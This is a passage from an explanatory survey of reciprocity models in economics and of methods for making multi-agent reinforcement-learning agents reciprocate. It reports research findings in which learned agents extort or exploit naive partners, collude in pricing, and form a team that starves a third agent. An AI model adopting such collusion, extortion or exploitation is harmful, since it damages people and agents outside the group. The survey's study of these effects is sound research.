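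Bob goes to boxing in both cases, but Ann strictly prefers to join him in the first and strictly prefers to go to the opera alone in the second. A payoff table cannot represent both preferences, because it has one number for Ann when both go to boxing and one for when she goes to the opera alone, and the first cannot be both higher and lower than the second.

The economist Van Kolpin argued that conventional game theory can still handle such cases if players choose their beliefs as part of their strategies. Baumann and Baumann explain why the simple version of this fails. In a game with two actions each, every player would choose an action, a belief about the other's action and a belief about what the other expects. That gives each player eight options and the table 64 cells, and in only four of them are all the beliefs correct. Players could also choose beliefs because they are pleasant.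 In the running game, a player in mutual defection has a utility of X − 0.25. It would rather believe that it was exploiting a cooperator, which gives 6X + 0.25, so mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium. In a fairness equilibrium, players can change only their actions. (A more elaborate construction, with two utility functions in order of priority, does work.)

Rabin's argument applies to reinforcement learning. In a Markov game with only one state, the agents' reward functions are a payoff table, so no reward that depends only on states and actions can reproduce Rabin's preferences in every game. Such a reward can reproduce them in some games. For example, the utilities of an inequity-averse player also make both mutual cooperation and mutual defection equilibria of the running game. But with the same rewards, the agent would cooperate with a partner who had no choice.

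A designer can fix this by adding information to the state. If the state records which actions Bob could have taken, the reward can favour returning his cooperation only when he was free to defect. If the players move in turn and the state records their moves, the reward can depend on what Bob did earlier. These additions are enough when kindness depends only on what the other agent did and could have done, but sometimes kindness also depends on what the other agent expected.

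### Reciprocity when one player moves first

Rabin's model works on a table of strategies, so it ignores the order of moves. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, illustrate the problem using a prisoner's dilemma where Ann moves first and Bob sees her move. If the stakes are small enough, Rabin's model has an equilibrium in which Ann cooperates and Bob plans to cooperate whatever she does. Because Ann never defects in this equilibrium, the model doesn't require that Bob would still want to cooperate if she did, and in experiments second players almost never cooperate after a defection.

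Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's players update their beliefs after every move and treat each move as deliberate. If Ann defects, Bob stops thinking that she is kind. Each player's utility is

U = own material payoff + Y × own kindness × the other's perceived kindness

where Y is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity. Kindness is now simply the payoff given minus the equitable payoff, so its unit is points.

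In the running game at its original stakes, Bob always defects after Ann defects. If she cooperates, his response depends on what he thinks she expected:

- If she expected him to cooperate too, she meant to give him 4 points when she could have given him 1. His equitable payoff is 2.5, so her kindness is 1.5.
- If she expected him to exploit her, she meant to give him 6 points when she could have given him 1. His equitable payoff is 3.5, so her kindness is 2.5.

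Bob loses 2 points by cooperating and Ann gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile for him if 4Y times her kindness is at least 2. He needs a Y of at least 1/3 in the first case but only 1/5 in the second, because Ann is kinder if she cooperates without expecting anything back.

If Bob's Y is 1/4, it is between the two thresholds. He then defects if Ann is sure he will cooperate, and cooperates if she is sure he will defect. Her expectation can be correct only if he cooperates half the time. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret such probabilities as shares of a population, so half of the people in Bob's position would cooperate.

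If Bob's Y is above 1/3, he returns cooperation, so Ann can get 4 points by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then an equilibrium even if she is selfish. But it can fail if she is too reciprocal. If she thinks Bob expects her to defect and plans to defect in reply, she considers this unkind. If her own Y is also above 0.4, she gives up 3 points to hurt him, and both defect as they expected.

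Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also had to change Rabin's definition of a wasteful strategy. Suppose the stakes are small and Ann expects Bob to return her cooperation. Cooperating then gives both of them more than defecting does, so defecting is wasteful by Rabin's definition. Bob's equitable payoff is therefore what he gets when she cooperates, which makes her kindness zero, so he defects. But if Ann expects him to defect, cooperating is a sacrifice, and he wants to repay it. Whatever she expects, he does something else, so the game has no equilibrium. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid this by counting a strategy as wasteful only if another one is at least as good for everybody whatever the other players do, and sometimes better. As a result, Ann's cooperation counts as kind even when she cooperates purely for profit.

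Rabin recognised a related weakness in his model. In one example, a person leaves money in a joint project and trusts a partner to share the larger proceeds. The model implies that the partner will take everything, because the trusting person hoped to gain, but Rabin thought it plausible that people reward trust.

Rabin proved that every game has at least one fairness equilibrium in which nobody is kind, because pursuing one's own material payoff never requires kindness. The sequential model gives a more hopeful result for the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. Continuing takes 1 point from the player and gives the other 2, so selfish players stop at once. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger show that if there are four turns and the second player's sensitivity Y is above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to continue to the end, because each player who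 continues leaves the other in no doubt that it has been kind. Longer games require less sensitivity, because more kindness has built up by the last turn.

Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested the theory of sequential reciprocity by recording people's choices and asking about their beliefs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. Second movers behaved as the theory predicts. About 80 percent of first movers did what was best for their material payoff, their reciprocal utility or both, and nearly all the others were kinder than the theory predicts. The first-mover result is weak support for the theory, because a purely selfish choice also counted as consistent with it.

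### Putting beliefs into the state

When Bob's Y is 1/4, he treats two cases with identical histories differently. Ann had the same options and cooperated in both. The cases differ only in what she expected him to do, which a record of past moves doesn't include.

A designer could add an estimate of Ann's expectation to the state. An ordinary learning algorithm could then find Bob's best action for that fixed estimate, but it would not make the estimate correct, as equilibrium also requires. If the agent could adjust its estimates to get more reward, it might learn to believe whatever gave it the most reward, which is also the temptation in Baumann and Baumann's enlarged game. The designer would have to train the estimates separately, for accuracy.

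Even accurate estimates would keep changing, because Ann's expectations depend on Bob's policy, which changes as he learns. Her kindness also depends on what he *would* have done if she had defected, a situation that may never arise. The value of Bob's move after she cooperates therefore depends on his plans for a different branch of the game. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger note that this rules out the usual method of solving games by working backwards from the last move.

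### A version without beliefs

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, thought that models with beliefs about beliefs were too complex and had too many equilibria for most practical uses. Their alternative is an altruism weight that changes with the other player's behaviour. In its simplest form, the second mover's utility is

u = m + θy

where m is the second mover's material payoff, y is the first mover's and θ is the second mover's "emotional state". A positive θ represents gratitude and a negative θ represents resentment. It depends partly on status, such as whether the first mover earned that role, and partly on how well the first mover has treated the second.

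Cox and colleagues measure this treatment as the most that the second mover can still secure minus the most it could have secured after a neutral move. They can then divide this difference by the range of possible values. In the running game, Bob can secure at most 6 points if Ann cooperates and 1 if she defects. If 3.5 is neutral, the measure is 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection. Suppose θ is 1.2 times this measure, so it is 0.6 after cooperation and −0.6 after defection. If Ann cooperates, Bob's utility is 6.4 from cooperating and 6 from defecting, so he cooperates. If she defects, his utility is −3.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so he defects.

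If Ann was forced to cooperate, the range of possible values is zero, and Cox and colleagues set the measure to zero. Bob then defects unless something else makes him altruistic. This model therefore treats forced cooperation as Rabin's does, and it uses only the first mover's choice and the alternatives. A designer could include it in a reward function if the state contains the history and the available actions.

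However, it cannot distinguish between Ann expecting Bob to exploit her and Ann expecting him to cooperate in return. It also gives Bob nothing to respond to if they both choose at the same time.

Cox and colleagues describe an intermediate approach by the economist David Levine, in which a player gives more weight to another player's payoff the more altruistic the first player estimates the other to be. This estimate is also a belief, but it is about a lasting trait, so a player can improve it by watching how the other acts.

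### Do people match contributions out of kindness?

The best-known evidence that people cooperate conditionally comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001). The study put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained. The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. The students played only once, and the table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group.

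Thirteen of the 44 students wrote zero in every row, as a selfish student would have. Another 22 contributed more when the others contributed more, though only four of them matched the others exactly and most gave somewhat less. Six raised their contributions until the others averaged about half their tokens, then lowered them. The remaining three showed other patterns.

The researchers thought this could explain why contributions fall when people play such games repeatedly. For instance, if everybody gives 80 percent of the previous average, an average of 10 tokens drops to about 3 after five rounds, even if nobody is a free-rider.

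In *Conditional cooperation* (2018), Thöni and Volk combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that the original pattern was broadly stable. Armin Falk and colleagues' Global Preference Survey (2018) asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about traits including altruism and the willingness to return both favours and harm. Preferences differed considerably between countries, and even more between people in the same country. A model that gives every agent the same social preference therefore describes any of these populations poorly.

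People can fill in the table this way for reasons other than reciprocity. An inequity-averse person would also give more when others give more, and so might someone who misunderstood the game. In 2016 the biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people complete the same kind of table for a game against computers, where their contributions helped nobody else. About half still answered as conditional cooperators, and they were more likely than free-riders to have misunderstood the game.

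Confusion could also explain the decline in contributions, if people gradually learn which choices earn them more. They would then resemble the naive learners that drift into defection. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, concluded from data on 237 published games that such learning best explains the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, ran an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland that separated information about group members' decisions from information about participants' own earnings. Learning from their own earnings again explained the decline better than reacting to others did.

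Other experimenters disagree. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told people which strategy would earn them the most and found no significant effect on contributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required people to answer a quiz correctly before starting. By their measure, 2.5 percent of people in one experiment and 4 percent in another still misunderstood the game. They concluded that social preferences explain most contributions in games with other people, and suggested that people who contribute in games against computers may be following a social norm.

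Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 percent of people who had passed the quiz in the second experiment got a different question wrong, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. They also cited an earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent failed a comprehension question after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, lighter instructions, so they could not show that better instructions had removed the confusion. In their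 reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

The figures of 4 percent and 74 percent differ widely because the questions were different. Some people may know the most profitable contribution in a particular case without seeing that it is the same in every case. They could match others' contributions by mistake, so the share of conditional cooperators in these experiments probably overestimates the share of people who want to reciprocate.

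In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) ran what amounts to Rabin's forced-cooperation test on people. Participants filled in contribution tables for several similar games. In one game, the other group members had chosen their own contributions. In another, their contributions were copied from three outsiders, so a generous contribution was no longer a sign of kindness. In a third, a computer picked the contributions at random. In a fourth, the number heading each row was also random and had nothing to do with what anybody contributed.

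People still gave more when this irrelevant number was higher. Katuščák and Miklánek estimated that confusion and similar factors, such as being swayed by any number on the screen, accounted for about two thirds of conditional cooperation. Inequality aversion accounted for a quarter, conformity for a tenth, and reciprocity for almost nothing.

Seeing several similar tables in a row may have led people to fill them in alike, which would hide reciprocity. When the researchers gave each person only the first or the last version, the share due to confusion and similar factors fell to 59 percent, and to 45 percent among those who clearly understood the instructions. They did not repeat the comparison that isolates reciprocity with separate groups, so its share is less certain than the share due to confusion.

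Intentions seem to matter more in bargaining, where people face simpler choices. Cox and colleagues review an experiment by Sally Blount in which people accepted low offers more often when a random device made them than when a person did. In another experiment, by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, people's willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain either result, because the payoffs from accepting or rejecting were the same. But Cox and Cary Deck found that in a trust game, people repaid kindness significantly only when the experimenters could tell who had made which choice. Some of what looks like gratitude may therefore be a wish to look good to the experimenters.

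## How can reciprocity be built into a learning agent?

A designer can build an artificial agent to reciprocate, whatever explains conditional cooperation in people. Researchers have written reciprocity into the agent's decision rule or its reward, trained agents with partners that make reciprocity worth learning, and given agents reputations that affect how others treat them.

### In the decision rule

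Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, but in a game where cooperating takes hundreds of small steps there is no single move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted the rule to such games. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works as follows:

1. Before it meets a partner, the agent trains twice against a copy of itself. In one run both copies receive the pair's total reward, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each copy receives only its own reward, which produces a defecting policy.
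2. The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, it estimates how much more the partner can expect to earn than if it had followed the cooperative policy, and adds the difference to a running tally.
3. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than the partner gained.
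4. The agent then goes back to cooperating.

In the running game, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points over mutual cooperation but loses 3 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough to make defecting unprofitable. A partner that always defects anyway alternates between 6 points and 1, averaging 3.5, while the agent averages 0.5. The designer can reduce this exploitation by lengthening the punishment. With nine rounds of punishment for each offence, the defector averages 1.5 and the agent 0.9, close to the 1 point the agent would get by always defecting.

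Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating with it, if mutual cooperation is worth sufficiently more than mutual defection. In the running game, their condition holds when the discount factor γ is above 0.4, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation.

The tally measures the value of the partner's actions, so the partner can cooperate in different ways without triggering punishment. In the Coin Game, for example, it can take any equally good route to its own coins.

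However, the agent has to see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removes this requirement by having the agent monitor only its own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold, set between what it would earn by cooperating with a cooperator and by cooperating with a defector. In the running game these are 4 and 0, so the threshold might be 3.

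Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves them alone, they swim across the lake, mature and become worth 3 points to the other agent. The conditional agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. A partner that has lost the agent's cooperation can win it back sooner by giving the agent extra payoff, which they compare to apologising with flowers.

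Both methods need the partner's rewards during training to learn the cooperative policy. In October 2026, Morri and colleagues presented Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), which uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent learns what each combination of actions is worth to itself and how the other player is likely to respond to each of its actions. It estimates what the other player gets by calculating what it would earn itself if the roles were swapped.

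The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a multiple of this estimate, and the defecting policy maximises the agent's own value minus a multiple of it. In a single round of the running game, with a multiple of 1, the cooperative policy maximises the sum of the two payoffs. The defecting policy maximises the agent's own payoff minus the other's, so it is spiteful, whereas an amTFT agent that stops cooperating is only selfish.

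An amTFT agent decides when to switch between its two policies by adding up what its partner gained by misbehaving, whereas an RQA agent adds up its own losses relative to what it would expect from a cooperative partner. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit by being generous and use it later to defect. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then starts again from zero.

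Morri and colleagues tested the switch against an opponent that learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their prisoner's dilemma gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. Without the switch, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points and the opponent 3.7. With the switch, the two together scored 5.99 of a possible 6, whether the agent had trained beforehand or was learning both policies during the game. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 2 in total.

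The switch did less well in CleanUp-Lite, the two-player game of apples and a dirty river. Two PPO learners earned a total reward of 14. A PPO learner paired with a switching agent earned 16, and one paired with an agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 18, though results varied a lot between runs. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent, and a frozen partner can't clean the river.

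### In the reward

The imitators that Eccles and colleagues trained alongside selfish "innovators" learn to reciprocate because their reward includes the term

−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

The niceness of an innovator's action is how much it raises or lowers the imitator's expected future reward, compared with what the innovator would do on average in that situation. The imitator learns to estimate this from experience. It then applies the same estimates to its own actions, as if it were in the innovator's place, which works only if both agents have the same possible actions and payoffs. Recent actions count most, so an old offence matters less over time.

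Because the difference is squared, an imitator loses as much reward by being nicer than the innovator as by being less nice by the same amount, so it has no reason to go first. In Cleanup, with one innovator and four imitators, the innovator occasionally led the imitators to the river. These groups collected far more reward than groups of selfish agents, and the method also worked in Harvest.

An agent that only copied the innovator's moves, without the niceness term, did no better than a selfish one. Using the niceness term without copying worked in only some runs, because an imitator can't reliably judge actions that the innovator rarely takes.

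In the Coin Game, the imitators did better than selfish learners but worse than amTFT, which cooperates almost perfectly there. Eccles and colleagues think this is because a sudden switch between two very different policies gives the partner a clearer signal than a gradual change in niceness. But amTFT has trouble in games like Cleanup, where several divisions of labour give the same total reward and the agents have to settle on one.

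Zhou and colleagues call their agents Reciprocators. Suppose Ann is a Reciprocator and Bob is another learning agent. Bob's *value influence* on Ann is her expected return given his action, minus her expected return averaged over the actions he usually takes. It is positive if he treats her better than he usually would. Ann's value influence on Bob is defined the same way.

Ann also keeps an *influence balance*, which is roughly what she owes Bob:

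new balance = old balance + Bob's influence on Ann − Ann's influence on Bob

At each step she receives an intrinsic reward:

reciprocal reward = old balance × Ann's influence on Bob

The product is positive when she helps Bob while she owes him a favour, or hurts him while he owes her one. The following numbers are invented as an illustration.

| Step | Old balance | Bob's influence on Ann | Ann's influence on Bob | Ann's reciprocal reward | New balance |
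|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | +1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Bob does Ann a favour in step 1. She returns most of it in step 2 and gets a reward of 3 for doing so. In step 3 she does him another favour just as he harms her, and her balance becomes negative. If her next action makes him lose 1 point, she will get a reward of 1.5.

Ann's own favour in step 3 lowered the balance by as much as Bob's harm did. Zhou and colleagues subtract her influence so that the balance can return to zero. Otherwise, she would go on rewarding or punishing him indefinitely. But the subtraction also gives her the same reason to hurt him when he doesn't return a favour as when he harms her.

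Another odd effect of measuring influence against usual behaviour is that a completely reliable cooperator earns no credit. Suppose Ann cooperates in the running game and Bob cooperates with probability q. When he cooperates, his immediate influence on her is 4 − 4q, which is 2 points if q is one half and nothing if q is 1. Zhou and colleagues saw the consequences in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Once a naive learner cooperated predictably, the Reciprocator's reciprocal reward faded and the Reciprocator started to exploit the learner. The learner then defected more, the reciprocal reward returned, and the cycle began again.

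Cooperation was steadier in a version where the agents could calculate their returns exactly. The payoffs were those of the LOLA experiments, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. A Reciprocator averaged −1.03 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. M-FOS, the opponent-shaping method that learned to extort, scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when the two played each other, averaging −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06.

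An opponent could also try to manipulate the baseline by behaving badly until bad behaviour seems normal. To make this harder, the Reciprocators update their estimates of usual behaviour slowly, using several past episodes.

### In the training partners

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed whom the agents met in training and used neither a switching rule nor a reward for returning favours. At the start of each episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups and randomly set how much of each agent's reward went to the others in its group. An agent might therefore face a close ally in one episode and a complete egoist in the next. Each agent got only a noisy report of who shared with whom, and some agents got noisier reports than others.

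An agent that doesn't know whether another is a friend or an enemy has to judge by how the other behaves. Baker expected that this uncertainty would make agents responsive to one another, and that they would stay responsive when he removed reward sharing and told them so. In all his tests, every agent kept its own reward and had been told so.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards learned to defect. Baker's agents learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more often against a fixed defector than against a fixed cooperator. When he gave all agents identical noisy reports, they never learned to reciprocate and always defected. When the reports differed between agents but were equally noisy, the agents learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a defector. Reciprocity was also more stable when agents sometimes trained against earlier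 versions of themselves.

Baker's agents also learned to use reputations. In groups of three, two agents played at a time while the third watched. An agent that had only watched a fixed defector was more likely to defect when it later played against that defector. The agents were worse at remembering who had been loyal to them. They cooperated with an old partner more than with a defector, but far from reliably.

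In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, the agents had to form a team of two to do well. The two teammates learned to keep the third agent away from the food, so a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode. As with the pricing programs that learned to collude, the cooperation harmed those outside the group.

### In reputation

Two agents that will never meet again can't repay each other directly, but they may still have a reason to cooperate if other agents learn how they behaved and treat them accordingly. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. The simplest way to build it in is to show every agent its partner's reputation and leave the rewards unchanged.

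In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) built reciprocity into 500 Q-learners that played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Whether they learned to cooperate depended on how the system assigned reputations. Under a norm called Stern Judging, an agent gets a good reputation for cooperating with a partner in good standing or defecting against one in bad standing, and a bad reputation otherwise. Under Simple Standing, only defecting against a partner in good standing earns a bad reputation. Both norms led to cooperation once enough agents had learned to discriminate between good and bad partners.

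The population collapsed into defection under image scoring, which rates cooperators as good and defectors as bad regardless of who their partners are. An agent that refuses to help a known defector therefore damages its own reputation.

In Chiva Gil's model, a central system applies a fixed norm. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn how to rate each other. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. Every agent learned one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours. Ratings also affected rewards. If P is an agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, its reward is

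β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff

where β is the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on reputation.

Suppose that in the running game β is 0.5, cooperators have a reputation of 0.75, and defectors have a reputation of 0.05. Cooperating with a cooperator then gives a reward of 3.5, which is more than the 3.15 from defecting. The formula has a flaw in games with negative payoffs, because a bad reputation reduces an agent's losses as well as its gains.

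Ren and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0 in both games below.

| Payoffs to a lone defector and its victim | No reputations | Reputations visible, rewards unchanged | Reputations change rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and −0.1 | 0% cooperate | 95% | 100% |
| 1.3 and −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough to get the agents to cooperate when they could gain little by defecting, but not when they could gain more. They cooperated most when the researchers gave them a small penalty for disagreeing with others' ratings. Too large a penalty reduced cooperation in the hardest games.

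In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's objective entirely selfish and changed how it learns. In their game, a donor gives up some reward to help a recipient, who gains more than the donor loses and then rates the donor. Later donors can see these ratings. An ordinary learner has trouble connecting a donation it makes now with a gift it receives from a stranger much later.

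Their agent trains models of how the other agents donate and rate, using only public behaviour, and then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its own policy would affect its ratings, future gifts and total return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donating 1 more point raises the agent's reputation by 0.5, that each of three later donors gives 0.4 more points for every unit of reputation, and that a recipient gets 3 points for each point given. The agent would get back 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 1.8 points, more than it gave, so it would donate. With only one later donor it would get back 0.6, so it would keep its point.

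LOLA also calculates its effect on others in this way, but it does so by accounting for how it changes what another agent learns. Here the other agents have fixed policies, and the learner affects them by changing how they assess it.

In a population that mixed defectors with agents whose generosity depended on reputations, Lin's agent earned 99 percent of what full cooperation would have brought. Ordinary learners and an agent trained with Ren and colleagues' method almost completely stopped donating. Ren's agents had all learned together in the earlier success, while Lin's faced a fixed population alone, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. When the researchers ruled out direct reciprocity, so that agents could influence one another only through reputation, Lin's agent earned 79 percent.

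When the agent played a prisoner's dilemma against partners that used Stern Judging, it learned to exploit some partners in good standing. A selfish agent that has learned how a reputation system works will cooperate only as much as the system makes it worthwhile.

### What each method requires

Several of these methods depend on information or control that a designer may not have outside a simulation.

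| Method | Rewards | Other information | Largest group tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Both players', in training | Partner's actions | 2 |
| Income threshold | Both players' in training, own in play | None about the partner | 2 |
| RQA | Own | Both players' actions | 2 |
| Imitators | Own | Innovator's situation and actions | 5 |
| Reciprocators | Everyone's | Everyone's actions | 2 |
| Baker's random sharing | Designer redistributes all rewards in training | Others' actions | 5 |
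| Learned reputation rewards | Ratings change every agent's reward | Neighbours' actions and reputations | 400 |
| Reciprocity gradient | Own | Public actions and ratings | 30 |

The learned reputation rewards are the hardest to use among agents with different owners. A rating reduces an agent's reward only if the agent's designer has agreed to let it, and the owner of a selfish agent has no reason to agree.

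### Retaliation after mistakes

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in the running game and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other, averaging 3 points each instead of 4. A second mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both of them defecting. If mistakes continue, even very rarely, the two average 2.75 points each in the long run, the same as if they tossed coins to choose their moves. Baker lists this inability to recover from errors among the safety problems that agents could cause if they learn when to defect.

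An amTFT agent punishes for only a limited time, but two amTFT agents can still keep punishing each other. Suppose each has a threshold of zero and punishes for one round. When one defects by mistake, the other punishes it, and the first agent counts that punishment as a new offence. The pair then behaves just like two tit-for-tat players. Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof avoids this problem because it assumes a partner that knows when it is being punished and cooperates again afterwards.

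Raising the threshold above 2 points helps because one mistaken defection then goes unpunished, though an exploiter can also defect once without punishment. The tally doesn't go down when the partner cooperates, so a second mistake a thousand rounds later could still trigger retaliation. Eccles and colleagues' imitators avoid this because they gradually forget.

Another remedy is for a tit-for-tat player to forgive each defection with probability f. A partner that defects once gains 2 points and then loses 4(1 − f) on average, so a patient selfish partner still has no reason to defect as long as f is at most one half. If both players forgive half of all defections, a mistake leads to only one further defection on average. Forgiving more often would end the retaliation sooner, but a selfish partner would then gain by defecting.

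### Finding the culprit in a group

Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because each player then knows who defected, and the punishment can fall only on the defector. Larger groups have neither advantage. In the common fund described earlier, every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of four members. If one member contributes a dollar less to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses 50 cents, but so do the two members who did nothing wrong. If they reciprocate too, they will then contribute less.

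A Reciprocator keeps a separate balance for each of the other agents, and it isolates the influence of one agent's action by holding everyone else's fixed. This helps identify who caused the harm, but the Reciprocator still needs a way to respond to that agent alone. Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs of agents. Eccles and colleagues used groups of five, but each group had only one innovator, so the imitators never had to decide whose behaviour to match.

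Reputation makes it easier to single out defectors. In Chiva Gil's and Lin's games, agents meet in pairs, so each can refuse to help a particular defector. Ren's agents must treat all four neighbours alike, but they rate each one separately, and a bad rating reduces only that neighbour's reward.

An agent can't always repay the agent that helped it. Suppose Ann can help only Bob, Bob can help only Carol, and Carol can help only Ann. All three still gain if everyone helps. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a graph-based version of tit-for-tat for such cases.

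### Regard for others or a way to shape them?

Zhou and colleagues say their reward is meant to shape other agents' behaviour and doesn't encourage "cooperation for cooperation's sake". But the reward gives a Reciprocator a reason to return favours even when it can no longer influence other agents' behaviour.

Suppose Ann and Bob are in the last round of the running game, so Bob can't respond to what Ann does. She expects him to cooperate, and she usually cooperates half the time herself. Cooperating gives Bob 4 points and defecting gives him nothing, so her influence on him is +2 if she cooperates and −2 if she defects. If her balance is B and the reciprocal reward has a weight of 1, cooperating gives her 4B more in reciprocal reward than defecting does. It also gives her 2 fewer points from the game, so she cooperates if B is at least 0.5.

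By the definition used here, Ann has a reciprocal preference, whatever her designers wanted it for. An agent that uses the reciprocity gradient has no such preference, and it would donate nothing in an encounter it knew was its last. The difference also matters to weaker partners. In Zhou and colleagues' tournament, the naive learner did nearly as well as its opponent when it played a Reciprocator, but M-FOS, which counts only its own payoff, took advantage of the naive learner.

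Even so, none of these rewards takes intentions into account. If Bob is forced to cooperate, his action is the same as his usual one, so his value influence is zero and Ann has no reason to reciprocate. Rabin's model gives the same result. But Ann also has no reason to reciprocate if Bob always cooperates when he is free to defect. Rabin's model would count Bob as kind in that case, because it compares what he did with what he could have done. Ann's reward also treats accidental harm the same as deliberate harm.

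Peysakhovich and Lerer tested reciprocating agents on a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. The players do best together if neither tries to score. In a riskier version, the other player usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot, with the same average loss. An agent that monitors only its own rewards may not notice for a long time that its partner is trying to score, and defectors exploited it in short games. Defectors could not exploit amTFT, which judges each action by its expected effect. But amTFT would still punish a clumsy partner as readily as a hostile one if their actions had the same expected effect, and Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents need to understand the intentions behind actions as well as their consequences.

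## Do reciprocal agents hold their own against selfish ones?

A reciprocal design may not last if selfish agents earn more and people copy whatever earns the most. Economists study this competition with models of preference evolution, in which agents choose according to their own preferences but material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey the field and trace its formal method to a 1992 paper by the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. The modeller starts with a population of residents who all have the same preferences, then adds a few newcomers with different ones. Everyone plays an equilibrium given their own preferences. The modeller then compares the two groups' average points rather than their utility. If the newcomers earn more, their preferences spread through inheritance or imitation.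 A preference is evolutionarily stable if, in every equilibrium, the residents who have it earn more than any small enough group of newcomers.

For example, a selfish player in the running game would get 6 points against a cooperator, while a player who dislikes exploiting cooperators gets 4. The dislike explains the second player's choice, but only the 2 lost points affect whether the dislike spreads.

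### When nobody can see what others want

Selfish agents win if preferences are private, the population is very large and partners meet at random. Alger and Weibull cite proofs by Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), and proved a version themselves. A rare newcomer with different preferences almost always meets residents, who can't tell it apart and so treat it like anyone else. Its preferences therefore affect its payoff only through its own choices, and no choice earns more against the residents than the one a selfish player would make.

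In the running game, inequity-averse players with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 cooperate as long as they think a stranger is at least 81 percent likely to cooperate. If selfish players join them and make up a share s of the population, the cooperators average 4(1 − s) points and the selfish players average 6 − 5s, which is always more. Selfishness therefore spreads until about 19 percent of the population is selfish. The inequity-averse players then no longer trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects.

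Everyone now earns 1 point, so selection between the two preferences stops. Four fifths of the population still prefers to cooperate with cooperators, but nobody cooperates. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that selfishness is stable against preferences that lead to different behaviour.

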